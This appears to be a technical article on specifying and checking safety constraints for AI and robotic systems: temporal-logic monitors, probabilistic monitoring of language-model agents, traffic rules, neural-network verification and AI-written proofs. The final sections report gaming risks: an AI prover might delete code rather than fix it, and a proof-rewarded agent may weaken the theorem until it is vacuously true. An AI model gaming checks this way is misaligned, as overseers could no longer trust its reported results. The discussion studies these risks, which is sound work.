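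$$G(bed \rightarrow X\,\neg robot)$$

Both are safety properties. An engineer can often recognise a safety property from the form of its formula, without thinking about prefixes. The first step is to rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, which turns the grace rule into $G(\neg bed \vee X\,\neg robot)$. If the only temporal operators left are $X$, $G$ and the weak until $W$, the formula is syntactically safe and always describes a safety property. ($\varphi\,W\,\psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, or forever if $\psi$ never does.) The rule "if the oven is on, it must eventually be off", $G(on \rightarrow F\,\mathit{off})$, fails this test because it contains $F$. A formula that fails may still describe a safety property, but finding out takes more work.

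### From a formula to a monitor

A program can check a formula on a running system by translating the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads a trace. The automaton's current state is its memory of the trace so far. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an underwater robot that has to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order. The robot's position doesn't show what it still has to visit, so the automaton has a separate state for having visited only the shipwreck.

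The grace rule needs three states. "Clear" means that there was no bed at the last step, "keep out" that there was one, and "violation" that the robot has broken the rule. The automaton starts in "clear" and moves as follows:

| Current state | No bed, robot out | No bed, robot in | Bed, robot out | Bed, robot in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | clear | keep out | keep out |
| keep out | clear | violation | keep out | violation |
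| violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |

Suppose the robot is in corridor b when a bed arrives, leaves in time, and comes back as soon as the bed has gone:

| Step | Robot in b? | Bed in b? | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | clear | clear |
| 2 | yes | yes | clear | keep out |
| 3 | no | yes | keep out | keep out |
| 4 | yes | no | keep out | violation |

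The robot and the bed are in exactly the same positions at steps 1 and 4, yet only step 4 breaks the rule. No list of forbidden states in terms of $robot$ and $bed$ could separate them. (The strict rule would have reported a violation at step 2.)

The hospital may not mind what happened at step 4, but the formula forbids it because the robot must be out by the next step even if the bed has gone. To allow it, the engineer can write $G((bed \wedge X\,bed) \rightarrow X\,\neg robot)$, which requires the robot to be out only if the bed is there at both steps. Running a few short traces through the automaton is an easy way to find such surprises.

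Used as a monitor, the automaton reads each new state of the system as it arrives and raises an alarm when it reaches "violation". It has no state for "the rule will hold forever", so it can report only that nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986), the automaton has no state for violations either, and a violation occurs when it has no transition to make.

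The monitor stores one automaton state however long the robot has been running, so each check is fast. But translating a long formula into an automaton can take a lot of computation, because the automaton may need an enormous number of states. The same kind of automaton can also be the basis of a shield, which blocks actions that would lead to a violation.

### Measuring how nearly a constraint was broken

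In LTL, a robot that passes a bed with a centimetre to spare gets the same verdict as one with three metres to spare. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with numerical signals, such as distance or speed, and can attach a time interval to each temporal operator, so that $G_{[0,10]}$ means "always during the next ten seconds". It can also give a formula a number, called its robustness, instead of just true or false.

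Take the rule "distance is always at least 1.5 m". If $d(t)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle at time $t$, the robustness is

$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(d(t) - 1.5\big)$$

Suppose the robot records distances of 2.4, 1.9 and 1.6 metres. The differences from 1.5 are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the robustness is the smallest of these, 0.1. The positive value means that the robot kept the rule, in this case with ten centimetres to spare. If the next sample is 1.3, the robustness of the whole trace falls to −0.2, and the negative value means that the robot broke the rule.

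In other formulas, "always" and "and" take the smallest robustness value, "eventually" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) suggests that such values might help when a rule has to be relaxed, since they distinguish small violations from large ones. But because robustness depends only on the worst moment, a robot that comes 20 centimetres too close for one second scores the same as one that does so for an hour. And if a rule combines metres with kilometres per hour, the smallest value depends on the units, so someone has to decide how to scale them.

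The calculation also ignores whatever happens between samples. If the samples above are one second apart and the distance can change by up to 2 metres per second, the robot could have come as close as 0.75 metres to the obstacle between the readings of 1.9 and 1.6. The true robustness would then be −0.75 rather than 0.1. If the distance were sampled every tenth of a second, it could fall at most 0.1 metres below the lower of two neighbouring readings between samples.

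In *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026), the rule for cars is that a collision with the vehicle in front must always be more than two seconds away. The program forecasts how the cars will move and checks the rule at key moments, such as the closest approach or the point where a car reaches its top speed, instead of at fixed time steps. In one example, a car travelling at 5 metres per second comes to a fork, and on each branch there is another car 5.5 metres ahead, measured bumper to bumper. The car on the left is also travelling at 5 metres per second, so the gap stays the same and going left obeys the rule. The car on the right is travelling at 2 metres per second, so going right breaks the rule because the gap would close in about 1.8 seconds.

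These verdicts depend on the forecast, which assumes that the other cars keep their present acceleration.

### Bounding the chance of a violation

A language-model agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation, so a forecast with one future for each choice doesn't suit it. Computation tree logic (CTL) handles many possible futures by adding $A$, "on every path", and $E$, "on some path". The formula $AG\,\neg unsafe$ means that no possible future ever reaches an unsafe state. This is usually too strict for a learned system, because some unlikely path will nearly always lead to an unsafe state.

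Probabilistic temporal logics replace "every path" with a number. For example,

$$P_{\le 0.01}\,[F\,unsafe]$$

means that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. This is a temporal version of the probabilistic constraint, the level between hard and soft.

Calculating the chance requires a model with probabilities, which Wang and colleagues learn from records of past runs. An expert picks a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of true and false values becomes one state of the model. A program then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state. In their data, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases, so that move gets a probability of about 17%. Possible moves missing from the records get a small probability, since they may just be rare. The result is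 a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

Some invented numbers show how the calculation goes. With the stove on and the agent in the kitchen, say it turns the stove off 70% of the time and leaves the room 30% of the time. Once it has left, it comes back 80% of the time and stays away too long 20% of the time. Let $x$ be the chance of eventually staying away too long if the agent is in the kitchen, and $y$ the chance if it has left. To keep things short, assume that turning the stove off ends the danger. Then

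$$x = 0.3y, \qquad y = 0.8x + 0.2$$

which gives $x \approx 0.08$ and $y \approx 0.26$. If the monitor intervenes whenever the chance of staying safe falls below 80%, it will do nothing while the agent is in the kitchen but step in as soon as it leaves, well before the ten minutes are up.

In simulated driving, the monitor built by Wang and colleagues warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance when set to a threshold that produced no false alarms. With stricter thresholds, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a violation. In household tasks, prompting the agent again when the risk was too high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed about 80% of the tasks it had completed without a monitor. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again.

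The probabilities describe the recorded runs, so the chance that the program calculates may be far from the real one if the hospital or household changes, or if a new language model replaces the old one. The assumption that only the current state matters can also fail, unless the predicates include the relevant history, such as how long the agent has been out of the kitchen.

### Household agents in SENTINEL

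Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, use temporal logic to test language-model agents on household tasks in simulators. They sort safety rules into three kinds:

- State invariants must hold at every step. While a fire source is on, nothing flammable may be next to it.
- Ordering constraints concern what comes after what, and use $F$, $X$ or $U$. An unplugged appliance must stay off until someone plugs it in again.
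- Timed constraints set a limit, such as turning off the oven within ten minutes.

They leave timed constraints out of the tests because the simulators don't keep time accurately enough.

To produce the rules, experts tagged types of object with hazards, such as "dangerous appliance" or "liquid", and wrote templates for each hazard. A program then filled in the templates with the objects in each scene. In a kitchen with a stove and a microwave, for example, each appliance gets its own "must eventually be off" rule.

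SENTINEL checks agents at three levels. It tests whether models can translate rules from English into LTL, then checks high-level plans against the formulas before the agents act. Finally, the agents carry out tasks in 211 simulated scenes, five times per task, and the program merges the runs into a tree by joining those that begin the same way. Checking the tree with CTL avoids repeating work on the shared parts. Checking 100 runs this way took 0.82 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds for checking each run separately.

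The figures below are for text-only agents, which newer models have since overtaken:

| Model | Plans not rated safe | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 69.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.8% | 73.1% |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the safest plans, but it broke a rule in nearly two thirds of its runs. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how agents and controllers carry out a plan. In 20 tasks the agent had to move a lit candle, and a rule required it to stay more than half a metre from anything flammable. GPT-5 completed none of its 100 runs safely. In one of them, the controller moved the candle straight past a towel. A plan such as "pick up the candle, put it on the shelf" doesn't include the route. The plans and the runs used different simulators and tasks, however,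 so their results aren't fully comparable.

Violations were much more common on long tasks than on short ones. GPT-5 broke a rule in about 14% of its runs on short tasks and 90% on long ones. Some of this increase is expected for any "always" rule, because the rule must hold at every step. An agent with an independent 1% chance of breaking such a rule at each step would complete 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time.

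An agent can also keep such rules by achieving very little. On long tasks, Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model that works from images, had no violations in 88% of its runs but completed only 5% of the tasks. Zhan and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent completes a task without a violation. For Gemma on long tasks, this was under 2%.

The "eventually" rules cause a different problem. They are liveness properties, which no finite run can strictly violate, so the checker has to assume that nothing happens after the run ends. One of the example prompts gives the agent a goal in which the oven is on, along with the rule that an oven that is on must eventually be off. In an infinite run, the agent could satisfy both by turning the oven off after reaching the goal. If the run ends when the agent reaches the goal, no plan can satisfy both. A rule with a deadline would avoid the conflict,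 but it would be a timed constraint.

Even so, formulas proved much more reliable than asking a language model to judge the runs. Without them, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. As Zhan and colleagues acknowledge, "no violation" in SENTINEL means only that none occurred in the runs sampled.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Household rules are short and their authors could choose the wording, but traffic rules come from legislators and courts, who never had to make them work as formulas. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) says that automated vehicles usually have these rules scattered through their software, and argues for stating them explicitly in one place. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) first writes the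 rule with abstract predicates such as "keeps a safe distance", and then defines each predicate in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations.

German law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle in front to stop safely if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, write this in metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time intervals. In shortened form, their rule is

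$$G\big(ahead \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}(cut\_in \wedge P\,\neg cut\_in) \rightarrow safe\_distance\big)$$

Here $ahead$ means that another vehicle is in front in the same lane. The operators $O$ and $P$ refer to the past. $O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some point in the last three seconds", and $P$ means "at the previous step". A vehicle that is cutting in now but wasn't at the previous step has just begun to cut in. The rule therefore requires a driver to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead, unless that vehicle started cutting in within the last three seconds. Without this exception, a driver would break the rule as soon as another vehicle swerved in front, much as the robot breaks the strict rule when a bed arrives.

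The predicate $safe\_distance$ needs a formula of its own. If the driver's vehicle has speed $v$ and can brake at $a$, the vehicle in front has speed $v_f$ and can brake at $a_f$, and the reaction time is $t$, the required gap is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_f} + vt$$

The safe distance is the distance the driver needs to stop, minus the distance the vehicle in front needs, plus the distance the driver covers before reacting. Maierhofer and colleagues use a braking rate of 10 metres per second squared for the driver's vehicle, 10.5 for the vehicle in front, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. When both vehicles are travelling at 108 km/h, the safe distance is about 11 metres. That reaction time may suit a computer, but a human driver's is closer to one second, which would raise the safe distance to about 32 metres.

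Other terms in the law needed numbers as well:

| Term | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane, at 10 km/h or less | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| only slightly faster | less than 20 km/h faster | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| abrupt braking, with nobody in front | slowing by more than 2 m/s² | Maierhofer and colleagues |
| substantially faster, when overtaking | at least 10 km/h faster | Esterle and colleagues |
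| dense traffic | at least eight vehicles within 20 metres | Esterle and colleagues |

Some of these figures have a legal basis. The 10 km/h for overtaking comes from a court ruling about trucks, which Esterle and colleagues apply to cars for lack of a better source. German regulations don't define "overtaking", but the courts have held that passing is enough, even if the driver doesn't change lane and return.

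Maierhofer and colleagues ran their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each a few seconds long. Only 63% kept the safe distance throughout, even though the rule's short reaction time makes it lenient, and 78% kept to the speed limits. 37% obeyed every rule tested. Every vehicle obeyed the rule against reversing and U-turns, but since no driver in the recordings attempted either, this shows only that the rule doesn't raise false alarms. Any formula of the form $G(p \rightarrow q)$ is true of a trace in which $p$ never happens. Esterle and colleagues therefore also count violations as a share of the time when a rule applied. On that measure, drivers failed to leave a safe gap to the vehicle behind in about a quarter of lane changes.

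A high violation rate can mean that people drive badly or that the formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues suspect the formula if the rate is close to 100%, and they used recorded traffic to correct their predicates. Writing the rules out also exposed a conflict in the law. Traffic on a motorway's main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let others merge in turn. The regulations don't make merging an exception to right of way, so where both rules apply, a driver can't obey both. Esterle and colleagues formalised the merging rule and left right of way for later.

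## How stating a constraint differs from testing and verifying it

Recorded traffic helped Esterle and colleagues correct their formulas, but even a correct formula leaves open whether a given system obeys it. Take the hospital's original rule, that the robot must not enter a corridor where someone is moving a bed. For corridor b, it looks like this in linear temporal logic:

$$G\big((\neg robot \wedge X\,robot) \rightarrow X\,\neg bed\big)$$

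The robot must not go from outside the corridor at one step to inside it at the next if someone is moving a bed there at that next step. The engineers can write this constraint before training a controller. To find out whether the trained controller satisfies it, they can test, verify or monitor the controller.

### Testing

Suppose the engineers run the controller on 3,000 delivery trips in a simulated hospital. If it breaks the rule on one of them, they know that it can, and the recording shows how. If it never breaks the rule, they can only estimate an upper limit on how often it would.

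Let $p$ be the chance of a violation on one trip. If the trips are independent, the chance that $n$ trips in a row go well is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trips the bound is 0.1%, or one violation in a thousand trips. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 trips without a violation would occur less than 5% of the time.

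A bound of one violation per thousand trips is weak for a busy fleet. If 24 robots each make 50 trips a day, a rate of 0.1% means more than one violation a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineers would need three million trips without a violation.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital resembles the test. If the simulated porters always walk and the real ones sometimes run, the bound doesn't apply to the real hospital. It also doesn't apply to deliberately difficult test cases, which are usually better for finding faults but aren't a random sample of ordinary trips. If the engineers retrain the network, they have a different controller and must start counting again.

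### Verification

A verifier is designed to cover every case instead of a sample. In the usual scheme, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, the verifier takes three inputs: a model $S$ of the system, a model $E$ of its environment, and the property $\Phi$ that the system should satisfy in that environment. It returns "yes" with a proof or "no" with a counterexample, unless it runs out of time. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would extend this scheme to whole AI systems.

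For the robot, $S$ would include the network's weights and a model of how the robot steers and brakes. $E$ would describe where beds can appear, how fast they can move and what the robot's sensors report about them. A "yes" then covers every trip the models allow, including some so rare that three million tests would probably miss them.

The proof applies to the real hospital only as far as the models describe it accurately. If $E$ limits beds to 1.5 metres per second, the proof doesn't cover a porter who runs with one. The engineers could remove the limit, but if a bed can appear anywhere at any moment, one can appear just as the robot enters a corridor, and no controller that ever enters a corridor will pass. They need an $E$ that is loose enough to include the real hospital but tight enough that a good controller can succeed.

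$S$ can be wrong too. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a team that asked the language model Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude returned more or less the textbook version of Etcd's algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code, so proving a property of the model wouldn't have shown that Etcd had it.

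### Monitoring

A monitor, such as the automaton for the grace rule, reads the trace of the real robot in the hospital. It doesn't need $S$ or $E$, so it can catch the running porter that $E$ leaves out. But it checks only the trips the robot makes, and unless it also predicts violations, it reports them only after the robot has entered.

| | Needs | If there is no violation | If there is a violation |
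|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | a system to run and cases to run it on | the violation rate is probably below $3/n$ in conditions like those of the test | the system can break the rule in the test conditions |
| Verification | models of the system and its environment | the rule holds in every case the models cover | the model can break the rule, and the real system may be able to |
| Monitoring | sensors or logs on the real system | the rule has held so far on this run | the system has broken the rule |

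Testing, proof and monitoring all take the rule as given. If "enter" means that the robot's whole body is inside the corridor, a robot that habitually stops halfway through the doorway could pass the tests, the proof and the monitor.

### Conditions on a network's inputs and outputs

A neural network on its own is easier to verify than a robot in a hospital, because a simple network is just a function. It takes an input $x$ and computes an output $f_w(x)$, where $w$ stands for its weights. Its properties usually have the form

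$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x, f_w(x))$$

The precondition $P$ picks out some inputs, and the postcondition $Q$ is what the output must satisfy for all of them.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of collisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The inputs are the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft, the angle $\theta$ at which it appears, its heading $\psi$ relative to one's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (COC), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

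Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks in 2017. The third has this precondition, in feet, radians and feet per second:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960$$

and this postcondition:

$$y_{COC} > \min(y_{weak\,left},\, y_{weak\,right},\, y_{strong\,left},\, y_{strong\,right})$$

In words, if another aircraft is close, almost straight ahead and flying almost straight towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The numbers define exactly which situations the property covers, but the property is a weak requirement. The aircraft are approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in less than a second, yet any advice to turn satisfies the property, even a turn in the wrong direction. A proof would therefore show that the network never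 advises "clear of conflict" in these situations, but not that its advice prevents a collision.

Another common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't lead to a wrong answer. Seshia and colleagues write it as

$$[\mu(\delta) < \beta \wedge \delta \in \Delta] \Rightarrow f_w(x+\delta) \notin T(x)$$

Here $x$ is a particular input, such as a picture of a bed, and $\delta$ is a change to it. $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\mu(\delta)$ is the size of the change, which must stay below $\beta$. $T(x)$ is the set of wrong answers, such as every label except "bed". The formula means that no permitted change smaller than $\beta$ makes the network mislabel this picture.

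The property is "local" because it covers only pictures close to $x$, and someone must already know the correct label for $x$. If it instead required every pair of similar pictures to get the same label, only networks that give every picture the same label would satisfy it, because a series of tiny changes can turn any picture into any other. Seshia and colleagues' global version avoids this problem by requiring only that the two outputs be similar, but someone then has to define "similar".

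### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

A toy network shows the basic method. It takes two sensor readings, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and puts out a speed:

$$y = \max(0,\, a-b) + \max(0,\, b-a)$$

The rule is that $y$ must never exceed 1.5. There are infinitely many possible readings, so the verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values. Since $a-b$ lies between −1 and 1, each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, which puts $y$ between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the rule because the calculation doesn't account for how the terms are related: they can't both be large at once.

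The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If $a$ is at most 0.5, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1.5. If $a$ is at least 0.5, the two limits swap, and $y$ is again at most 1.5. The two cases cover every possible input, so the verifier has proved the rule.

The best current tools work in much the same way, but they track sloping lines instead of plain ranges, which gives tighter limits. They can also split on what individual neurons do, as well as on the inputs. A large network may need an enormous number of splits, so verifiers often run out of time. They usually also search directly for a counterexample, because splitting cannot prove a false property.

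### VNN-LIB and Vehicle

Different verifiers can read the same property if it is in VNN-LIB, the format that the competition uses. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. For the ACAS Xu property, it contains the limits on the five inputs and then these lines:

```
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

`Y_0` is the score for "clear of conflict", so the file describes a case in which that advice has the lowest score. If the verifier returns "unsat", no such case exists and the network satisfies the property. Integrity constraints in logic programs also describe a situation in order to forbid it. An engineer who writes down the desired behaviour by mistake will learn only whether that behaviour can occur, not whether it always does.

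The first version of VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions, so researchers who wanted to check predictions about a power grid built the formulas for the grid's constraints into the network. Part of the specification was then inside the system being verified. The first version also couldn't express properties that involve several networks, or several runs of one network. Version 2.0, which came out in 2026, allows nonlinear formulas and multiple networks.

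Units are another source of mistakes. Networks generally work with rescaled inputs, and a distance of 1,500 feet reaches an ACAS Xu network as roughly −0.304. Vehicle, a specification language by Matthew Daggitt and colleagues, lets the engineer write the property in ordinary units and with named conditions, roughly like this:

```
forall x . directlyAhead x and movingTowards x
             => not (advises clearOfConflict x)
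```

The engineer defines each name separately, and Vehicle translates the whole property into queries for a verifier. It can also turn the property into a training penalty, or pass a verified result to a theorem prover as part of a larger proof.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules concern more than one run of a system. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example of a bank's loan model. If the model denies someone a loan and the person's income then falls, it should still deny the loan. Neither the first denial nor a later approval is wrong by itself, so a checker has to compare two runs. Properties that take $k$ runs to check are called $k$-safety properties. The rule that a person with no income should be denied a loan takes only one run to check.

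Christakis and colleagues designed a language called NOMOS for such properties. The loan rule could look like this, with income as feature 1 and with 0 for "denied" and 1 for "granted":

```
input x1;
var v1 := getFeat(x1, 1);
var v2 := v1 - randInt(1, 1000);
var x2 := setFeat(x1, 1, v2);
requires v2 >= 0;
output d1;
output d2;
{
  d1 = predict(x1)
  d2 = predict(x2)
}
ensures d2 <= d1;
```

The program takes an applicant, makes a copy with a lower income, and runs the model on both. The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. Nobody has to know whether either applicant deserves a loan, which helps when there is no agreed right answer.

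NOMOS can also describe comparisons across many runs. In a game where a learned controller lands a spacecraft on the moon, lowering the ground gives the controller more time and should make the landing easier. Because the game is partly random, the specification runs it ten times from each starting position, with the same ten random seeds, and requires at least as many successful landings from the easier position. This is called a 20-safety property because it compares 20 runs.

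The tool that comes with NOMOS tests these properties but doesn't verify them. It picks inputs at random until it has used up its budget. Christakis and colleagues applied it to eight models and 52 properties, counting a property separately for each model, and found violations of 33. The tool found no violations of the other 19, but that doesn't show that there are none.

The loan rule would be hard to check with a monitor, which normally receives only the real applicant's data. The monitor would have to create a poorer copy of that applicant and run the model again. The rule itself may also be wrong for some loans, such as subsidised loans open only to people on low incomes.

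### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

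The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, solved 46%.

The 94% is impressive, but it depends heavily on which problems the organisers included. These are five of the benchmarks:

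| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | What the property allows to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 1,080 | the wording of a sentence, as a box in a 30-dimensional space |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | each pixel value, by up to 1/255 of its range |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | the camera's position or angle, by amounts such as 0.01 mm |
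| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | between one pixel and all 150,528 |

Nearly a third of the problems involve the tiny safeNLP networks, and only 18 involve the largest network, which is still small next to a large language model with billions of parameters. Some of the changes are also small, such as moving a robot's camera by a hundredth of a millimetre. The camera will move more than that whenever the robot drives over a join in the floor.

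The safeNLP benchmark also shows how much a verification result can depend on the way words are translated into numbers. One of its networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. For each example sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variations with the same meaning and converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. They then drew the smallest box containing these points, and the verifier checks whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may lie outside it.

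Robustness is harder to prove when larger changes to the input are allowed. For one benchmark, the designers trained image classifiers to be robust and then tried to prove that they were for every test picture. A network trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel labelled 84% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35%.

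Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. To catch such errors, one benchmark contains hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods are likely to miss. Rounding causes subtler problems, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but a computer rounds at every step. A network that satisfies a property in exact arithmetic may therefore violate it very slightly when it runs. This is another way $S$ can differ from the real system. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers fixed the software for checking counterexamples, which makes borderline results repeatable but doesn't show which are right.

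### Why "detect every pedestrian" has no such formula

It is easy to write down the form that this property would take:

$$\forall x:\; pedestrian(x) \Rightarrow f_w(x) = \text{"pedestrian"}$$

Nobody knows how to define $pedestrian(x)$. Here $x$ is a grid of pixel values, and the definition must be an exact condition on those values that is true whenever the picture shows a pedestrian, including one in a wheelchair, in fog or half hidden by a van. If somebody could write that condition, the car could use it directly and wouldn't need the network. Robustness can't replace the definition, because it only extends labels that people have already given to particular pictures.

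Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, as in their rule that an emergency brake must keep a moving car more than a set distance $\Delta$ from everything around it:

$$G\,[\,moving \Rightarrow dist(x_{AV}, x_{env}) > \Delta\,]$$

This formula doesn't mention pixels. In the model $E$, a pedestrian is simply an object with a position.

Under the rule for the whole car, the network's failure to detect a pedestrian also matters only if it leaves the car too little distance to stop in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Its camera takes ten pictures a second, the first when a stationary pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, and $\Delta$ is 2 metres. The car travels one metre between pictures until it brakes. If the network misses the pedestrian in the first 18 pictures,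 the car can still stop just as it reaches 2 metres, which satisfies the rule because it is no longer moving. If the network also misses the pedestrian in the 19th, the car will still be moving at that distance and will break the rule.

This only partly solves the problem. To prove that the network detects the pedestrian soon enough, a verifier needs a model of which pictures the camera could take, and that model is nearly as hard to write as $pedestrian(x)$. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from a rule for the whole system, but they use these constraints to decide where to look for counterexamples and don't regard them as a specification of the network.

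One of the competition's benchmarks avoids this problem by using a neural network to generate the pictures. Given a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, the network draws a road with a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the given distance. The property has an exact formula with only five inputs, but the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, and real roads may look different.

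### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs was a major reason so little software was verified. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about twenty person-years. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model can write proofs and a small, reliable program can check them. If a proof is invalid, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

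Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project on this scale. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries have no learned components, but the same three inputs appear, and it is easier to see exactly what the proofs cover.

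*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project built on the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The project combined each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V processors, with added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Software then generated the theorem to prove, which states that the program finishes normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Here $S$ is the compiled program, $E$ is a formal model of the processor and Linux, and $\Phi$ is the property that the program never crashes.

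Claude wrote proofs for 239 harnesses, typically about 600,000 lines each, and the Rocq proof checker accepted them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, and for each one it corrected the library and proved the theorem for the corrected version. Because it could also have removed whatever code might crash instead of fixing it, the project penalised changes and logged them for people to inspect.

People have to trust the theorem, the models of the processor and Linux, and Rocq itself, but they don't need to read the 600,000 lines. The models cover only single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a processor design much less common in servers than x86. Leip (2026) has since announced a similar proof for an x86 program (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

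Errors can also lie in code that a proof does not cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fed random data to a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the language of the proof. Testing found the error because a test also runs the code that the proof assumes is correct.

Lim and colleagues object mainly to the theorem. A harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that order. Their example is a small library that can open a stream of data, read from it and close it. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, and the proof that it never crashes is valid. But the library is still unsafe, because it limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes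 twice from a stream of 64, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

Lim and colleagues constructed this example themselves, but the harnesses do leave out many functions. Across 29 of the libraries, they called an average of only 22% of the available functions. Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write new harnesses that turn the input data into any permitted sequence of calls, and these reach 89%. The agents defined which sequences are permitted by writing rules in linear temporal logic, such as $\neg read\;W\;open$, which means that nothing may be read before the stream is open. The new theorems are harder to prove because they cover sequences of any length, and Lim and colleagues have published them as challenges for others.

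So even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to choose what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, reach the same conclusion, pointing out that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. In one of their examples, a program had to formalise the false step "$3^x = 5$, so $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the right answer is 45). It declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the statement became vacuously true, and a checker would accept a proof of it.

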